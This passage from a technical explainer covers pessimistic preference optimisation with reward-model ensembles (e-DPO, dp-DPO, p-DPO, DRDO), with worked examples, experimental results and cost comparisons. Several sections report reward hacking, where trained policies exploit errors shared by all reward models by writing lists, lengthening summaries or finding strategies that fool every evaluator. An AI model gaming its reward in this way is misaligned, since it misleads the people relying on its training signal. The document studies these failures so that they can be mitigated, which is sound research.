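$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r_i\in S}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_i(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i(x,y)]\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

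The difference in square brackets is the policy's advantage, its average reward minus the reference model's. Preparing for the worst reward model in a set is called pessimism, and researchers in offline reinforcement learning have long used it. A small set may contain no good reward model, while a very large one will contain some member that penalises any change from the reference model, so the best policy is the reference model itself.

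In the earlier three-response example, suppose that one reward model scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and another scores them at 1, 1 and 0. With β = 1, each has its own optimal policy. The last two columns give the advantage minus the divergence:

| Policy | A | B | C | Under model 1 | Under model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal for model 1 | 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.243 | −0.028 |
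| Optimal for model 2 | 0.247 | 0.617 | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.090 |

If model 2 is right, the policy trained on model 1 is slightly worse than no training. The policy trained on model 2 gains at least 0.090 whichever model is right, so it is the pessimistic choice.

Fisch and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a shortcut for finding it. For any reward, the maximum value of advantage minus divergence is β times KL(π_ref ‖ π_r), where π_r is the optimal policy for that reward. This forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses. The reward model with the lowest maximum is therefore the one whose optimal policy is closest to the reference. According to the theorem, one can take the optimal policy for each reward model in *S* and keep the one with the lowest forward KL divergence. Here the divergences are 0.243 and 0.090, so this method correctly selects the policy with 0.090.

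However, the theorem needs a condition that the paper doesn't state. Its proof swaps the maximum and the minimum, which is valid if *S* contains every weighted average of its members but can fail if *S* is a short list of reward models. Suppose there are two responses, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 1. The theorem selects a policy that writes one of the responses 73% of the time and has a worst-case value of −0.34, while the reference has a worst-case value of 0. If *S* included the average of the two reward models, which scores both responses at 0.5, the theorem would correctly select the reference.

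### The loss in practice

Fisch and colleagues turn the theorem into a loss that developers can minimise on a fixed dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = \min_{r_i\in S}\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i,\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term is the smallest d-DPO loss across the reward models in the set, and the second keeps the policy near the reference. (This γ is unrelated to the exponent in DRDO's focal weight.) The method is called e-DPO with several reward models and dp-DPO with one.

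The minimum selects the reward model that the policy already fits best, not the lowest reward, and Fisch and colleagues make this choice separately for each batch of pairs. Suppose the reward differences for a pair are 3, 1 and 0.2 under three reward models. Before training, the policy's implicit reward difference is 0, so the losses are 9, 1 and 0.04, and the policy starts by learning from the third model. The rule therefore tends to favour reward models with small differences at first. This is cautious if the large differences are errors, but it wastes information if they are right.

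The forward KL penalty also repairs a weakness of d-DPO that has nothing to do with ensembles. When the data contain only A and B, d-DPO has zero loss for a policy that writes C, the worst response, 99% of the time. That policy has a forward KL divergence of 2.69 from the reference, so the penalty counts against it. As γ becomes very small, the combined loss selects the policy closest to the reference among those that fit the pair:

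| Response | Reference | Bad policy | With a very small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.0052 | 0.365 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.0048 | 0.335 |
| C (not in the data) | 0.30 | 0.9900 | 0.300 |

C keeps its reference probability, while A and B share the rest in the ratio set by the teacher. Developers don't need to sample gibberish for the penalty to work, because any probability that moves to gibberish has to come from responses that the reference model writes, and the penalty measures that drop. Fisch and colleagues found that their penalty reduced the fall in the winners' and losers' probabilities, even though it used neither the winners nor the losers.

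### Pessimism with one reward model

Proposition 4 shows that the penalty is a form of pessimism even when *S* contains a single teacher. Suppose training ends at a policy whose distillation loss is λ. This policy is the closest to the reference, in forward KL divergence, of all policies with a distillation loss of λ or less, because a closer one would have a lower total loss. Each of those policies is optimal for some reward that nearly matches the teacher's, so dp-DPO is pessimistic over all these rewards.

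The condition missing from Theorem 2 isn't a problem for dp-DPO, which uses a single teacher. If two rewards are both within λ of that teacher, so is any weighted average of them. With several teachers, an average of rewards close to different teachers can be far from all of them, so the guarantee is better supported for dp-DPO than for e-DPO.

The policy's implicit reward differences may still be very close to the teacher's, though. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the teacher's reward difference is 2, and β = 1. The policy then settles at an implicit reward difference of 1.82 with γ = 1, and 1.998 with γ = 0.01, the largest value in the main experiments. In this example, the penalty hardly protects the policy from a wrong score on a pair in the data. It mainly affects responses outside the data.

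Adding the same penalty to DPO gives p-DPO. If the penalty is estimated from the responses in the preference pairs, the implicit reward gap stops growing at log(β/γ − 1), whereas in DPO it grows without limit. For β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the limit is log 9 ≈ 2.2, the same as for label smoothing at *p* = 0.9. Both methods give ambiguous and obvious pairs the same limit.

### Summaries with a skewed length preference

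To test these methods on distorted data, Fisch and colleagues used the relabelled TL;DR pairs, in which the judge oracle's choices had replaced the human ones. From these they built seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each. The longer summary won in 20% of the pairs in one set, 30% in the next, and so on up to 80%. The policies and reward models all started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model. After training, the judge oracle scored each policy's summaries, and the researchers measured the gain over the fine-tuned starting model, which scored about −1.

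For d-DPO and dp-DPO, they trained one reward model on the skewed set. For e-DPO, they drew five subsets of it, in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time, and trained a reward model on each.

| Share of pairs won by the longer summary | Result |
|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | d-DPO, dp-DPO and e-DPO all beat DPO and IPO (*p* < 0.01), and e-DPO was generally best |
| 70% and 80% | d-DPO was best and beat DPO and IPO (*p* < 0.01) |

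The paper plots the scores at each setting but does not list them in a table. All the methods improved on the starting model, even when the longer summary won 20% or 80% of the pairs. p-DPO did no better than the distillation methods, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the reward model rather than the penalty. The error bars reflect the choice of test prompts. Pilot runs varied little between random seeds, but the researchers did not check this for every method.

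To find out why the ensemble helped, they recorded which reward model the policy fitted best on each training example. When the data favoured short summaries, the best-fitted reward model had often been trained on a subset that favoured long ones, and vice versa. The rule for choosing a teacher may explain this. Early in training, the loss favours reward models that score the two summaries similarly, and a reward model that favours length will score a good short summary only slightly above a worse, longer one.

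The same tendency may have hurt e-DPO on the sets where the data favour longer summaries. The judge oracle also favours longer summaries, so a policy trained on these data learns a bias that the judge shares. e-DPO draws on reward models with the opposite bias, which moves its policy away from the summaries the judge favours. d-DPO's lead in these sets therefore does not prove that a single reward model is more robust.

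To build the five subsets, the researchers also had to know that length was the problem. If the longer summary wins only 20% of 30,000 pairs, it wins 6,000, so a subset in which it wins 80% of the time can contain at most 7,500 pairs. Someone who didn't suspect a length bias would have had no reason to discard the other 22,500. Fisch and colleagues also tried building an ensemble from different checkpoints of one reward model's training run instead, but it brought no gain.

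On data without an artificial skew, the differences were small. The paper describes the methods as performing similarly on unbiased data, although on TL;DR the distillation methods still beat DPO and IPO when long and short summaries won equally often. On Helpfulness, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the answers:

| Comparison | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-DPO against fine-tuned start | 65.8 | 1.3 | 32.9 |
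| d-DPO against fine-tuned start | 65.6 | 1.0 | 33.3 |
| DPO against fine-tuned start | 64.2 | 1.0 | 34.8 |
| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7 | 3.4 | 46.9 |
| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2 | 3.6 | 48.2 |

d-DPO exactly tied with DPO. e-DPO won 2.8 points more often than it lost, a difference that would take about 4,700 test prompts to distinguish from chance.

### Why similar reward models share errors

The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. If each of *k* reward models has errors with variance *v*, and any two have a correlation of *c*, the variance of their average error is

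$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

| Correlation | 3 models | 5 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33*v* | 0.20*v* | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67*v* | 0.60*v* | 0.50*v* |
| 0.9 | 0.93*v* | 0.92*v* | 0.90*v* |

When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, adding more models is almost useless. Reward models fine-tuned from the same language model on the same labels are likely to make the same errors, since they start with the same representation of text and learn the same quirks of the data.

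Eisenstein and colleagues, several of whom later worked on e-DPO, tested how much the starting model matters. They pretrained the T5 language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the reward models were about equally accurate. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on TL;DR with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when used to pick the best of 16 new responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time. Reward models from the same run agreed more often, and scored each other's choices too highly.

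The researchers then averaged the scores of five reward models and used the result to pick the best of many sampled summaries. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the fine-tuned policy. This win rate averaged 85.3% for a single reward model, and was 87.3% for five that shared a pretraining run and 90% for five from different pretraining runs.

Even the varied ensemble did not stop reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Policies trained for helpfulness formatted about half of their answers as lists, compared with only 8% of the answers in the preference data. TL;DR summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. In each case all five reward models had learned the same association, and the ensemble showed no uncertainty. Members of an ensemble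 tend to disagree about close calls on inputs similar to the training data, but on inputs far from it they can all extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

Coste and colleagues had been more hopeful. They used five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the reward head and the order of the data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of its labels. Choosing the best of up to 12,500 responses with either of the two conservative rules led to no overoptimisation, and final scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model, or 75% higher with flipped labels. The plain mean did lead to overoptimisation when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01, but a single reward model needed one 20 times as large, which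 lowered its performance.

The different sources of labels may explain the disagreement, since Eisenstein and colleagues used human choices. It may be easier for a small network to imitate another network than people, which would leave fewer errors that all the ensemble members share.

More recent evidence supports the pessimistic reading. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using other language models' judgements of its solutions as the reward. Replacing a single evaluator with several made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy fell, because the model had found strategies that worked on all the evaluators.

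### The ensemble that DRDO beat

Nath and colleagues trained their three reward models for e-DPO on the same data with the same settings, changing only the starting values of the reward head. Their ensemble had even less variety than Coste and colleagues', where the order of the data also changed. The reward head is a tiny part of the model, and every other layer started from identical weights. The three models' errors were probably highly correlated, though nobody has measured this. If so, Nath and colleagues' e-DPO was close to dp-DPO with one teacher.

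The teachers also differed in quality. Nath and colleagues trained DRDO's oracle with the extra language term, which they found improved generalisation, but trained e-DPO's reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss alone. DRDO's summaries beat e-DPO's 78% of the time, and its better teacher may be part of the reason.

They also argue that e-DPO is roughly three times as expensive as DRDO because it needs three reward models. This is nearly right when the policy is much smaller than its teachers. If training cost is proportional to the number of parameters and every model sees the data once, a 1.3-billion-parameter teacher gives these ratios:

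| Policy | One teacher plus policy | Three teachers plus policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.6 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.0 | 6.6 | 1.7 |

(The middle columns count billions of parameters trained.) The ensemble took even less compute in Fisch and colleagues' experiments. Based on their training speeds, a policy took an estimated 890 chip-hours to train and a reward model 130, so e-DPO with five reward models took about 1.5 times as much compute as d-DPO with one. They tried seven values of β, and the same reward models work for all seven runs, so the four extra reward models added only about 8% to the total compute.

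Like d-DPO's single teacher, e-DPO's reward models take up no memory during policy training. In online reinforcement learning, every reward model has to score every new response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating the uncertainty of a single reward model to avoid this overhead. Pretraining is the expensive part of building a really varied ensemble. Developers could spend less by fine-tuning open models from different organisations, though the models' pretraining data overlap and the preference labels would be the same.

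### Cheaper substitutes

Developers can regularise a single reward model, as Nath and colleagues do with the language term. Yang and colleagues proposed this in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024). But the language term can't correct the labels. If short summaries win 80% of the time for no good reason, a regularised oracle will still learn to prefer them. *UMM-RM* (2025) also objects that single reward models can inherit systematic biases.

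Several methods keep some of the variety of an ensemble in a single network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts several linear reward heads on one shared model and takes the lowest score. This takes little compute, but errors in the shared layers affect every score. According to *UMM-RM*, one comparison found that ensembles of small adapters, which also change the inner layers, prevent reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

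Ramé and colleagues instead average the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into one. Developers still have to train every model, but they run only the average. The models must all be fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, because networks from different pretraining runs may store the same feature in different places, and averaging their weights would then mix unrelated features. Weight averaging therefore can't be used on the ensembles that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, whose members were pretrained separately. It may reduce errors that vary between fine-tuning runs, but not those that come from the shared pretrained model.

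A supervised loss can also act as pessimism, without any separate reward model. Liu and colleagues, in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), look for the best policy against an adversary that picks the reward. The adversary wants to make the policy's advantage over some baseline policy small, but pays a price if its reward fits the preference labels badly. For any given reward, one can write the best policy's advantage in terms of that policy's own probabilities, as in Theorem 2. If the order of the maximum and minimum can be swapped, the problem becomes

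$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where η is the weight on the advantage. The second term is supervised fine-tuning on the baseline's responses. If the baseline is the reference model, this is p-DPO with γ = ηβ. If the baseline's responses are the winners in the dataset, it is the supervised term that many developers already add to DPO.

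The result explains why that term can protect a policy, but results in practice are mixed. p-DPO did no better than distillation in Fisch and colleagues' tests, and ORPO scored about ten points lower with its supervised term than without it in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison. The argument doesn't apply to DRDO because, although its preference term includes a weighted supervised loss on the winners, the rest of its objective is not the DPO loss. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proposes another offline method that doesn't require several reward models.

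None of these substitutes can reveal an error shared by all the labels and all the models. Fresh preference data can, if people judge responses that the current policy wrote. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies began to write lists in half of their answers, so someone reading twenty of them would have expected about ten lists, compared with one or two in twenty answers from the preference data. Labels on such answers would show whether people like the lists, and the next reward model could be trained on those labels.

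A second reward model can be a cheaper check for overoptimization between rounds of labelling. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, and used one to train the policy and the other to check it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the two reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap probably understated the overoptimization. A second reward model from a different model family would be a better check.
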